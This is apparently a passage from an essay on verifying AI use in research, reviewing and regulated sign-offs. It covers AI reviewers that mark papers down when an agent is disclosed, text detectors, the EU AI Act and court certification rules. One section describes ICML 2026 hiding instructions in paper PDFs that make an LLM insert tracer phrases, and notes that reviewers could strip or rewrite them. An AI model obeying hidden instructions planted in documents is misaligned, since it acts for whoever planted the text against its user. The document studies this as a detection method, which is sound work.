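Other evidence is mixed. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, cite an estimate that revealing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But Leysen and colleagues describe a study in which machine-learning experts read three versions of an abstract: one written by people, one written by an LLM, and one edited by an LLM. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than those who had to guess did.

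Leysen and colleagues also ran an experiment to isolate the effect of the statement. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the text of the AI-use section. In one version, the authors reported using no AI. In others, they reported that AI had helped with writing, code or research. In another, they reported that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while they reviewed each step, and in another that AI had done everything. Six AI models then reviewed the papers in October and November 2026, producing 23,652 reviews.

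The researchers found no penalty for ordinary assistance. Average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 were between 0.07 points lower and 0.13 points higher than those under the no-AI statement, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings for the agent. When asked for a rating without a written review, Google's Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points on average and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took off 0.19. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, took off 0.11 on its most likely rating. All six reviewers marked papers down by between 0.22 and 4.12 points when AI had supposedly done everything.

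Even a small penalty can cause a paper close to the cutoff to be rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference at which one AI reviewer accepts the best 27.4% of papers, and changed the statement on one accepted paper at a time. For the three reviewers that penalised the agent, the share of accepted papers that lost their place was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than when the same reviewer reread the papers unchanged.

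The experiment used one wording for each level of AI use, so the models may have reacted to the wording. Of the versions that reported AI use, only the one in which AI did everything lacked a sentence taking responsibility. Human reviewers may also react differently from the models. But an author who used an agent and expects a reviewer like Argon has a reason to describe the agent's work as help. Most of the real statements already used words like "assisted", which could cover anything from fixing a program to running the whole experiment.

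### People who forget which ideas were theirs

People who want to be truthful about how much they contributed may not remember. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to think of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and then write a sentence about each. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, the participants saw the sentences again and had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

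| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The second row is the most worrying for disclosure rules. When AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote it up, participants were right about whose idea it was only 37.7% of the time, while guessing would have been right half the time. They usually claimed the AI's idea as their own. When they had the idea and AI wrote the sentence, they credited the idea to AI in more than a third of cases. They also overestimated how well they had remembered the sources of ideas by 12%.

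The task was artificial, because participants produced forty ideas in one session, switching between working alone and pasting from the chatbot. Somebody who spends months on a paper may remember its central idea better. But authors may also have to say what they contributed much more than a week later. If the engineer's beam fails a year after she signed, she may sincerely believe she found a problem that the AI system pointed out.

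Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, describes other ways honest scholars under-report. They may treat an early conversation with a model as scaffolding they later replaced, even if it shaped the argument. They may also compare themselves with someone who accepts whatever the model produces, and conclude that their own use was minor. Loi argues that the pressure to understate is greatest for the most important work, where authors have the most to lose. That claim is plausible, but it rests on reasoning, not empirical findings.

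### Text detectors

If authors will not or cannot say what AI did, a reader might try to work it out from the text. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which Saha and colleagues tested five AI-text detectors on 50,156 peer reviews. The detectors often labeled a review as LLM-written when a person had written it and an LLM had polished it.

Whether a detector is wrong to flag a review polished with an LLM depends on the rule. Under ICML's conservative policy, the flag would be correct because polishing with an LLM broke the rule. Under the permissive policy, which allowed polishing, the same flag would lead to a false accusation. A detector could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a complete ban but useless for enforcing a partial one. Testing it only on texts written entirely by humans or entirely by AI would not reveal this problem.

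A low error rate can also produce many false accusations. ICML received roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy. If humans wrote 40,000 of them without AI and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of those, that would be 400 false accusations. The organisers would then have to decide whether to punish people on that evidence, and the accused would have no document to prove their innocence.

### Hidden prompts at ICML 2026

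ICML's organisers chose a different method, described in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, hidden from human readers but visible to an LLM, to include both phrases in the review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to an LLM and copied its output, the phrases would usually appear in the review.

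This is close to the hard evidence that text detectors fail to provide. The chance of picking any given pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion. The organisers calculated a one in 10,000 chance that the method would wrongly flag any of the reviews under the conservative policy. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only reporting it.

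The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers.

It certainly missed many others. Most of the models the organisers tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the output, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. After the review process, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of reviewers whom the organisers had not caught. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed only 52.2% of a sample of reviews on no-LLM papers as human-written, though its errors make that figure hard to interpret.

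The method flagged 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy. If the survey was representative, and the 22.5% who admitted using an LLM did so in every review, a crude estimate is that the method caught about one violation in sixteen. The true rate would be higher if they used one only occasionally, and lower if some respondents lied.

With almost no false accusations, the penalty would then have to be about sixteen times as large as the benefit of cheating to meet the condition for truthful reports. The loss of a paper that took months to write is probably far more than sixteen times as large as the benefit of the hours a reviewer saves. Many reviewers still broke the rule, perhaps because they knew how to avoid being caught or did not expect anyone to look.

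When the method caught a reviewer, it proved that an LLM had processed the paper and that some of the LLM's output had ended up in the review, but not who had judged the paper. A reviewer who read the paper closely, reached her own verdict and asked an LLM to turn her notes into prose could submit a review containing the two phrases. So could a reviewer who asked an LLM for a verdict and pasted it in. The method would miss a reviewer who adopted an LLM's opinion and put it in his own words.

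The organisers said they were judging only whether someone had used an LLM after agreeing not to, not the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They could enforce the conservative policy because it depended on use alone. To enforce the permissive one, they would have needed to know which judgments a reviewer had delegated, and they took no action on the 2.9% of reviews that the method flagged under it. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under that policy admitted at least one prohibited use. Reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use often said they were unsure which uses were allowed.

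Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that what matters is whether the reviewer understands the criticisms in the review and can defend them. Ye considers it acceptable for an LLM to suggest a criticism that the reviewer then checks and agrees with. The Ghostty software project similarly tells contributors not to submit code they cannot explain without AI. A project can test this by asking questions, but a good answer shows only that the contributor understands the code now, not that she understood it when she submitted it.

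### The defence of disclosure duties

Supporters of disclosure duties can accept much of this and still think the duties worthwhile. People learn from the duties what their community expects, and readers learn what honest authors disclose. The duties also make concealment a lie, which an institution can punish if proof ever emerges.

ICML provides unusually good evidence on whether rules of this kind influence behaviour, because its organisers randomly assigned policies to some reviewers, all of whom had said they would accept either one. Pangram classed 48.2% of the reviews from those assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% from those assigned to the permissive policy. Its mistakes probably affect both groups similarly, so the difference is more trustworthy than either figure. Complying with policy was also the most common reason reviewers gave for not using an LLM. An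 expectation can therefore change what people do even when enforcement is weak.

But the people who changed their behaviour gave up something useful. Among reviewers who used LLMs, 76.3% said it saved them time. Some survey respondents complained that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". It is unclear what the conference gained. In a separate random assignment of papers, 27.0% of those under the ban were accepted, compared with 26.5% under the permissive policy. The researchers overseeing the reviews rated their quality slightly higher under the permissive policy, but these ratings measure how good a review looked, not whether its criticisms were right. A duty to disclose would restrict honest reviewers less than a ban, but those who answered truthfully could still be trusted less.

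Readers learn more from a statement that could hurt its author than from one that couldn't. Suppose AI only edited the text in 60 of 100 papers and ran the experiments in the other 40. The first 60 authors truthfully report that AI only edited the text. Of the other 40, ten admit that AI ran the experiments and 30 falsely claim that it only edited the text. A claim of light editing is therefore true in 60 of 90 cases, or 67%, barely more than the 60% a reader would have assumed without any statement. The ten admissions are all true, but authors will stop making them if readers punish them for it.

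Castellacci and colleagues argue that voluntary norms cannot fix this, because the burden of disclosing falls on the author while everyone shares the benefit. They want disclosure to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. Institutions can make it mandatory and standardised. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) had 31 academics write disclosure statements with and without a structured form, and the statements written with the form were longer and more complete. A form may also help people remember uses they would otherwise have left out. But a more complete statement is not necessarily more truthful, and the other evidence in this debate shows that verification is difficult.

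Leysen and colleagues suggest that a conference could instead require the statement but not show it to an AI reviewer. The organisers would still learn how their field uses AI, and authors would have less reason to lie. But the statement would no longer influence the decision, so the conference would be giving up the contribution-based rule and keeping only the survey.

The argument about liability is the strongest of the three, because institutions do sometimes find proof. ICML could act quickly because its reviewers had made a specific promise, and it did not have to show that any review was bad. An author's chat records might come out in a lawsuit years later. But the risk of such proof deters people only from making statements specific enough to be false. Loi's example is an author who writes that "AI tools were consulted during drafting", which would be true whether AI had corrected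 two commas or supplied the argument.

Specific questions would help, such as whether a model chose the experiments or wrote the first draft of the conclusions, because the answers can be plainly false. Proving a lie would still require proving that the author knew the answer was wrong. The author could claim to have forgotten which ideas came from the model and cite Zindulka and colleagues in support.

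## Using what colleagues know but cannot prove

Authors often work alone, so nobody else knows what AI did for them. An engineer in a shared office is easier to watch. The colleague at the next desk may have seen her spend two hours on the load calculation, or sign it between phone calls. Whether she checked it is then observable but not verifiable, because the colleague knows but cannot prove it. A rule based only on verifiable facts ignores that knowledge, although economists have shown that a rule could, at least in theory, use it.

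### A report, a challenge and a choice

Asking both the engineer and her colleague isn't enough. If the firm accepts whatever they agree on and fines them both when they disagree, they can avoid the fine by telling the same lie as well as by telling the truth. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, avoided this problem by having people act in turn, with a final choice that exposes a liar.

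A scheme of this type for the engineer could have three steps. It would start once the builders have gone ahead and it is too late to check. The amounts are invented.

1. The engineer reports whether she checked. If she says she did not, she pays €300 and the matter ends.

2. If she says she did, her colleague can accept the report, which also ends the matter, or challenge it. A challenge costs her €1,000 immediately.

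3. After a challenge, she either pays a further €1,500 or guarantees the beam, which means paying €50,000 if it fails. If she pays the €1,500, her colleague receives the €1,000 she has already lost. If she gives the guarantee, he pays a €1,000 fine himself.

The building's owner gets any money that does not go to the colleague. On the earlier figures, the beam fails in 1% of cases if she checked and 5% if she did not, so the guarantee costs her an average of €500 and €2,500 respectively. The table shows her total average cost, excluding the €200 for the check.

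| What happens | Her cost if she checked | Her cost if she did not | Colleague's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says she did not check | €300 | €300 | €0 |
| She says she checked, and he accepts | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| He challenges, and she pays the €1,500 | €2,500 | €2,500 | +€1,000 |
| He challenges, and she gives the guarantee | €1,500 | €3,500 | −€1,000 |

We can predict the outcome by working backwards from the last step. After a challenge, an engineer who checked will give the guarantee, and one who did not will pay the €1,500. Her colleague therefore gains €1,000 by challenging a lie and loses €1,000 by challenging the truth. Knowing this, an engineer who skipped the check will admit it and pay €300, because a lie would cost her €2,500. Since the check costs only €200, the engineer will do it in the first place, so nobody issues a challenge and no money changes hands.

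A court can enforce this scheme without finding out whether she checked, because it needs only the report, the challenge and her choice, which are all on paper. The scheme is also gentler than making her pay for every failed beam, because she bears that risk only if somebody challenges her. But a careful engineer who greatly dislikes risk might pay the €1,500 to avoid a 1% chance of losing €50,000, which would make false challenges profitable.

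Moore and Repullo proved that schemes with at most three stages can put almost any rule into effect when people can pay each other. Their general schemes are so elaborate that Moore and Repullo offered them "to demonstrate what is possible, not what is realistic", but they found simpler schemes for particular cases.

The disputed fact must, however, change what somebody would choose. Whether the engineer checked the beam can affect choices because a checked beam is less likely to fail. But a reviewer's choices may not depend on whether a criticism in her peer review came from her or a chatbot. If the criticism is equally sound either way, and nothing is likely to come to light later, she would make the same choices in both cases. No scheme of this type could then tell the two cases apart, even if a colleague had watched her write the review.

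### Maskin and Tirole's challenge, and renegotiation

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole built on this work in 1999 to question the theory of incomplete contracts. They showed that when both parties know the facts that affect their payoffs, such a scheme can often make those facts verifiable in effect, as Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) explain in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*. The managers of the power station and the coal mine could then reward effort that neither could prove. If Maskin and Tirole are right, an oversight rule need not ignore a fact merely because outsiders cannot establish it.

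Oliver Hart and John Moore replied the same year, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, that such schemes work only if the parties cannot renegotiate. The schemes deter lies and false accusations by threatening outcomes that are bad for both sides, but if the parties ever reached such an outcome, they would both prefer to write a new contract.

Suppose the engineer did check, and her colleague challenges her anyway. If they go on to the third step, she loses €1,500 on average and he loses €1,000. Cancelling the challenge would save them €2,500 between them. If they split the saving equally, as the managers do in Grossman and Hart's model, she pays him €250 to withdraw, so he profits from a false challenge. A careful engineer who expects this will see that checking would cost her €450, including the €200 check itself, so she does better to skip the check, admit it and pay €300.

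A public rule can limit renegotiation better than a private contract can. Courts usually enforce the latest agreement that both parties have signed, so two firms can hardly bind themselves not to renegotiate. A regulator could forbid people to withdraw a challenge, but that would not prevent deals made before anyone files one.

### A colleague who is not quite sure

So far we have assumed that the colleague is certain about what he saw. Suppose instead that he is right 99 times in 100, while the engineer always knows whether she checked. If he expects engineers to tell the truth, and she says she checked when he thought she hadn't, he will conclude that he was mistaken and won't risk €1,000 on a challenge. But then she can lie safely, so he has no reason to expect the truth.

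In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012), Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues analysed this problem in a scheme for a buyer and a seller. They showed that tiny doubts about the value of the goods can prevent the two from behaving even approximately as intended.

The damage might still be small. In the engineer's scheme, if she lied in one of every 100 reports of a check, a colleague who thought he had seen her skip the check would be right half the time, and he would neither gain nor lose on average by challenging her. In principle, the two could settle into a pattern in which she rarely lies and he sometimes challenges her.

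Aghion and colleagues also proved that tiny doubts can create a second, worse pattern of behavior. In their example, the buyer always says the goods are poor, and the seller never challenges him because the seller expects him to refuse the offer that follows a challenge. The buyer would refuse it, because he would take the challenge as a sign that the goods were poor.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does. The objection has some force for the second pattern, since an engineer knows whether she opened the file without a colleague challenging her. But it makes the first problem worse, because the colleague defers to her precisely when she knows more than he does.

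### What people did in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), tested such a scheme on 348 students in Melbourne. In each round, a buyer and a seller traded a container worth either 70 or 20 units of experimental money. Each privately saw a ball drawn from the container, and the ball's colour indicated the value. The buyer announced a value and paid half of it unless the seller challenged him.

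A challenged buyer paid a fine of 25 units and then had to accept or refuse the container at a new price. After an announcement of 20, the new price was 25, which was attractive only if the container was worth 70. If he accepted, the seller received the fine. If he refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid a fine.

When the colour always matched the value, sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and fewer than 5% of truthful announcements. Buyers therefore had a strong financial reason to be honest, but those who knew the container was worth 70 still said 20 in 30.8% of cases. They lied in 45.9% of cases when the colour was wrong 5% of the time, and in 52.2% when it was wrong 10% of the time. In a further test, an error rate of 1% produced about as many lies as one of 5%. Small doubts therefore led to much more lying than they would among people who calculated perfectly.

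Many buyers lied because they feared that sellers would challenge them for telling the truth. In a follow-up with 90 people, buyers put the chance of such a challenge at 30.4% on average, while the true figure was 9.1%. Most buyers, including most of those who told the truth, expected to earn more by lying, so some of the honesty probably came from conscience rather than the scheme.

The same fear could undermine the engineer's scheme. A false challenge would cost a careful engineer €1,500 on average, while checking saves her only €100 compared with skipping the check and admitting it. If she thinks the chance of a false challenge is more than one in 15, she does better to skip the check and admit it.

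In the experiment by Fehr and colleagues, the seller could spend money to make the goods more valuable, and the buyer could understate their value by a little or a lot. Most buyers told small lies, which sellers seldom challenged. When sellers did challenge a lie, buyers refused the new offer 80% of the time, although they would have been better off accepting it. Lower fines did not solve the problem. Buyers told the truth only 34.5% of the time, and 36% of pairs kept the scheme when they could opt out.

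The researchers think the buyers were retaliating. An engineer whose colleague has rightly challenged her could do the same. Giving the guarantee instead of paying the €1,500 costs her an extra €1,000 on average, but it leaves her colleague €2,000 worse off, because he loses €1,000 instead of gaining €1,000. Revenge therefore costs her 50 cents for each euro it costs him. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates that people in a similar experiment would give up between 17 and 46 cents to cost a challenger a dollar. On those estimates, the engineer's scheme would still work, but only just. If the payment were €2,000 instead of €1,500, revenge would cost her only 25 cents per euro, and many people would take revenge at that price.

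*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), the final version of the study, is more hopeful because it describes a redesigned scheme that achieved high rates of truth-telling. According to its online appendix, the new scheme makes sellers feel wronged exactly when they ought to challenge, so their anger overcomes their reluctance. A firm that knows its staff might design something similar. A regulator writing one rule for thousands of firms would find it much harder because, as the appendix also proves, any scheme of the original type fails for some mixture of vengeful and forgiving people.

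### Colleagues who cover for each other

The students in Melbourne met each partner at most once in each part of the experiment. Engineers in the same office may work together for years, and both save time if neither checks or complains.

Suppose the colleague also signs load calculations, and he and the engineer agree to confirm each other's reports. Each saves €200 per calculation, while the owner of each building bears an extra €2,000 in expected harm. Either could earn €1,000 by challenging the other, but would then lose the other's protection and have to spend €200 on every later check. If each expects to sign more than five further calculations, each earns more by staying silent than by challenging the other.

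A larger reward would make the agreement harder to keep. At €10,000, silence would be profitable only if the two expected more than 50 further calculations. But a larger reward requires a larger fine, which increases the fear of false challenges and gives them more to gain from settling privately. The firm could instead ask someone from another office to make the challenges, though that person would be less likely to know what the engineer did.

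Moore and Repullo recognised that in simpler schemes, employees who prefer to shirk may all settle on the same false story. Their three-stage design removes that possibility when people go through it once, but offers much less protection when the same two people go through it every week.

### What reaches the court

Organisations rarely use schemes with formal challenges and fines, but they use insiders' knowledge in other ways. In professional peer review, a second engineer may check a colleague's calculation for a beam before it leaves the office. If the beam fails, the court will see her signature and perhaps her comments. The comments may show that she found a mistake, but they reveal little about whether the first engineer looked for one.

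American states commonly prevent patients who sue from obtaining the records of hospital peer review committees, in which doctors assess one another's work. These laws sacrifice possible court evidence so that doctors will speak frankly and give the hospital better information.

Supervisors also judge work whose quality they could not prove. Economists call an arrangement a relational contract when it rests on promises that no court could enforce, but that people keep because the relationship is worth more to them than what they would gain by breaking one. Suppose the firm promises the engineer €250 for each calculation her supervisor sees her check, and each check is worth €400 to the firm. The firm would save €250 by refusing to pay once, but if she then stopped checking, it would lose €150 on every later calculation. It will keep its promise if it expects at least two more calculations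 from her. A temporary worker on her last day cannot rely on this, because the firm expects no more calculations from her.

An appraisal form or a record of a bonus shows a court what the supervisor thought, or at least what he was willing to write. An appraisal written before the beam failed is more credible than testimony given afterwards, when he may be trying to protect himself or the firm. But it is still an opinion about a fact that the court cannot examine.

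A whistleblower takes what she knows outside the organisation. Laws in many countries protect whistleblowers from dismissal, and some reward them. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who successfully sues over a fraud against the government normally receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. If a whistleblower can offer a court only her word, she is giving testimony that a vindictive colleague could also give. She is more useful if she brings hard evidence, such as a file log, or tells investigators where to find it.

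Tips that prove nothing can still make audits much more effective. In the earlier example, an accurate audit of a random 10% of reports needed a penalty of €2,500 and cost an honest engineer €25 on average. Suppose colleagues' tips lead the same auditor to investigate 40% of false reports but only 5% of true ones. A penalty of about €563 is then enough, and the average loss to an honest engineer falls to about €3.

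The auditor must still be able to tell honest engineers from dishonest ones. If he were equally likely to condemn either, the tips alone would determine who was punished, and people with a grudge could use them against rivals. A tip is therefore a good reason to start an investigation, but a penalty needs stronger evidence.

Inside the organisation, a manager can act on weaker evidence. If a colleague says the engineer signs AI drafts without reading them, her manager can send her next 20 calculations to a second checker, which costs the firm €4,000 at €200 each. If the colleague was wrong, the firm has wasted the money and perhaps annoyed a good engineer, but it can stop the checks and apologise. The manager can also use what he knows to decide whom to train, promote or trust with difficult work, and the firm bears much of the harm if he judges badly.

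A regulator who suspended the engineer's licence on the same colleague's word could do far more harm, and would have no reliable way to discover a mistake.

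## Human sign-off rules and what a signature proves

A regulator who cannot rely on a colleague's word usually asks for a signature. An engineer's signature on her load calculation, for example, is easy to produce in court and hard to dispute. But a sign-off involves several facts, and a record that proves one of them may be no evidence of another.

### The parts of a sign-off

Suppose the engineer approves the calculation in her firm's software at 16:42 on a Tuesday. If the beam later fails, a court may want to know who approved the calculation, whether she was entitled to, when she did it, which version she approved, what she stated, and whether she had examined it.

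The signer's identity is fairly easy to prove. The software records that somebody used her account, though that person might have been an assistant who knew her password. A physical security key with a personal PIN makes this less likely.

A public register shows whether the engineer had formal authority to sign, meaning she held a licence that Tuesday, and the firm's files show whether it had put her in charge. Her practical authority, meaning she could have refused to sign without getting into trouble, is harder to prove, but refusals leave records. On the earlier figures, if the firm's engineers approved 3,000 drafts, about 150 contained errors, and careful checks would have caught about 120. If the engineers sent back or corrected no drafts, they either did not check them or did not feel free to object.

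Authority also depends on what the software allows. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements, using a route planner as an example. In trivial monitoring, the driver can only accept or reject the one route offered. In an endpoint action, she chooses among several routes at the end. In involved interaction, she and the planner exchange questions and answers, which might lead to a train journey instead. An outsider can establish which arrangement existed by inspecting the software. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety but find that it makes responsibility harder to attribute. A single approval at the end makes it clear whom to blame, even if the driver had little influence on the result.

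The firm can easily prove when the engineer signed if the time comes from a server and not from her laptop, whose clock she could change. To prove which version she signed, the firm can have the software store a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing one digit of the calculation would produce a different hash, so the firm can show whether the builders used the file she approved.

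A sign-off record shows what the signer stated, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. An investigator might be able to disprove a specific statement such as "I compared every beam length with the drawings", whereas "Approved" commits the signer to very little.

Sign-off rules require a signature so that someone will examine what they approve, but the record cannot prove that they did. At most, the log can show that an approval came too quickly for a real examination.

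### Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

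Almost all of Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what overseers are able to do. An inspector can test the stop button and read the instructions, so much of the article is easier to verify than a duty to think about each decision. But a deployer could pass the inspection even if its overseers approved every output without reading it.

Overseeing an AI system "effectively" requires more than a working button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would establish that the overseer can reject a bad recommendation, while an experiment could measure how often she does.

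Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much the second person adds depends on whether the two people review each match "separately". Suppose a system produces 100 false matches, and either reviewer alone would catch 80. If they work independently, only four get past both. If the second confirms whatever the first confirmed, 20 get through. Either way, the deployer has two names on file for every confirmed match.

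Software can enforce part of the separation by hiding the first reviewer's answer until the second has given hers. The log can prove that the answer was hidden, but not that the two never discussed the case. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows both reviewers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. They could therefore cover for each other, like the two engineers in the same office.

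The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

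### The exemption for reviewed text

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Deployers who publish AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is artificial. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Editorial responsibility is easy to verify. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) explains that somebody must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and that readers should be able to find that person's identity and contact details easily. A newspaper can meet this condition with a notice on its website.

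Review is much harder to verify. The European Commission defines it as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least a check of the facts. Spell-checking and cursory approval do not count. In one of its examples of a failure, a second AI system edits an article before a human editor checks the grammar. The definition describes the right conduct clearly, but a reader could not tell that article from one whose editor had spent an hour checking the facts. Notes from the fact-check would help, but an AI system could write those too.

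A publisher who wants to avoid the label therefore has a reason to claim a review that did not happen. The fine can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But under the condition for truthful reports, even a large fine has little effect if investigators cannot tell a real review from a nominal one, in which somebody approves the output without really examining it.

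Under the guidelines, the exemption no longer applies if an AI system alters the substance of a text after the editor has signed off. A hash would show that the text had changed, but not whether a person or an AI system changed it. A publisher could avoid that question by requiring a new approval after any change.

Publishers can also sign a code of practice. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that signatories commit to having appropriate policies for human review and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility. The authorities will then focus on whether signatories have done what the code requires. An inspector can easily read a policy, but the guidelines state that merely having an editorial policy is not enough for the exemption. The risk is that inspectors will check the policy instead, because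 they cannot verify that anyone read the content.

The code (European Commission, 2026) defines the text it covers as text that has had no human review and for which no one holds editorial responsibility. Under the guidelines, text is exempt from labelling only if it has had human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An unreviewed article from a named publisher must therefore carry a label, even though it falls outside the code's definition.

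### Human involvement in automated decisions

Data protection law gives organisations a similar reason to claim that a person took part. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, for example by refusing her a loan, the organisation must tell her about it and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender does not owe her these safeguards if its staff were meaningfully involved in the decision.

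The law gives little guidance on "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not qualify. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators interpreting the equivalent EU rule expect the reviewer to know enough to assess all the relevant information and to have the power to reverse the outcome.

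California's privacy regulations set out the test for human involvement in more detail. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. To avoid these rules by relying on human involvement, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

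A business can prove some parts of the test more easily than others. A written delegation can establish the reviewer's authority. An examiner can test whether the reviewer knows how to interpret a credit score, although a training certificate is weaker evidence because skills fade. *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may lose the judgement needed to notice what is missing. No ordinary record proves that the reviewer analysed a particular applicant's file.

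Since January 2025, a different California law has required clinics and other health providers to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human when they use generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information. They may leave both out if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

If a clinician takes two minutes to read a message properly, 60 messages a day will take her two hours. She could instead click "approve" on all of them in a few minutes. The messages would still go out without a disclaimer, and the patient could not tell whether she had read them properly.

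### Court filings

Some American courts have required lawyers to certify how they used AI in legal documents. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The Northern District of Texas, where he sits, adopted a local rule in 2024 that requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared using generative AI. A party who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that no part of it was prepared that way. A lawyer who doesn't know that a junior colleague used a chatbot can therefore make a false certification by leaving out the disclosure.

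The other approach relies on the signer's ordinary duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document, however she wrote it, certifies that to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have or are likely to have evidentiary support. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit decided against adding a special AI certificate, reminding lawyers that they already had to check their filings and that using AI would be no excuse.

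*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known case of invented citations, shows how the ordinary duty works. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a filing in a New York federal court where he was not admitted to practise, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. Several of the cases it cited did not exist. Anyone with a legal database could check this, so the court did not have to begin with what either man had been thinking. It later found that LoDuca had read none of the cases he cited.

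A certificate would have added another false statement to punish, but would not have made the invented cases easier to find. It might still have reminded the lawyers to check, much as the ban on AI in peer review changed some reviewers' behaviour. But an honest lawyer who certifies that no AI was used has no document to prove it.

Rule 11 also misses most careless signatures, because nobody has a reason to investigate when a lawyer signs a sound AI-drafted brief without reading it. A fake case is strong evidence that nobody checked that citation, but a court learns little about whether anyone checked the citations when all the cases are real.

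### The engineer's seal

In the United States, engineers must put a seal on many of their documents, and generally may do so only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which represents the state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision.

Under the council's model rules, a digital signature must be unique to the engineer and under her sole control, outsiders must be able to verify it, and any change to the document must invalidate it. These rules would settle whether our engineer sealed the file the builders used, but not whether she was in responsible charge.

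State boards have some ways to investigate whether an engineer reviewed the work she signed. In Florida and California, an engineer in responsible charge should be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about the project's decisions. Her answers are better evidence than a signature, because she would have trouble explaining a calculation she had never read. They have the same limit as a programmer's answers about her code, since the engineer might have studied the calculation only after the board contacted her. Questioning engineers without notice, within days of signing, would make this harder.

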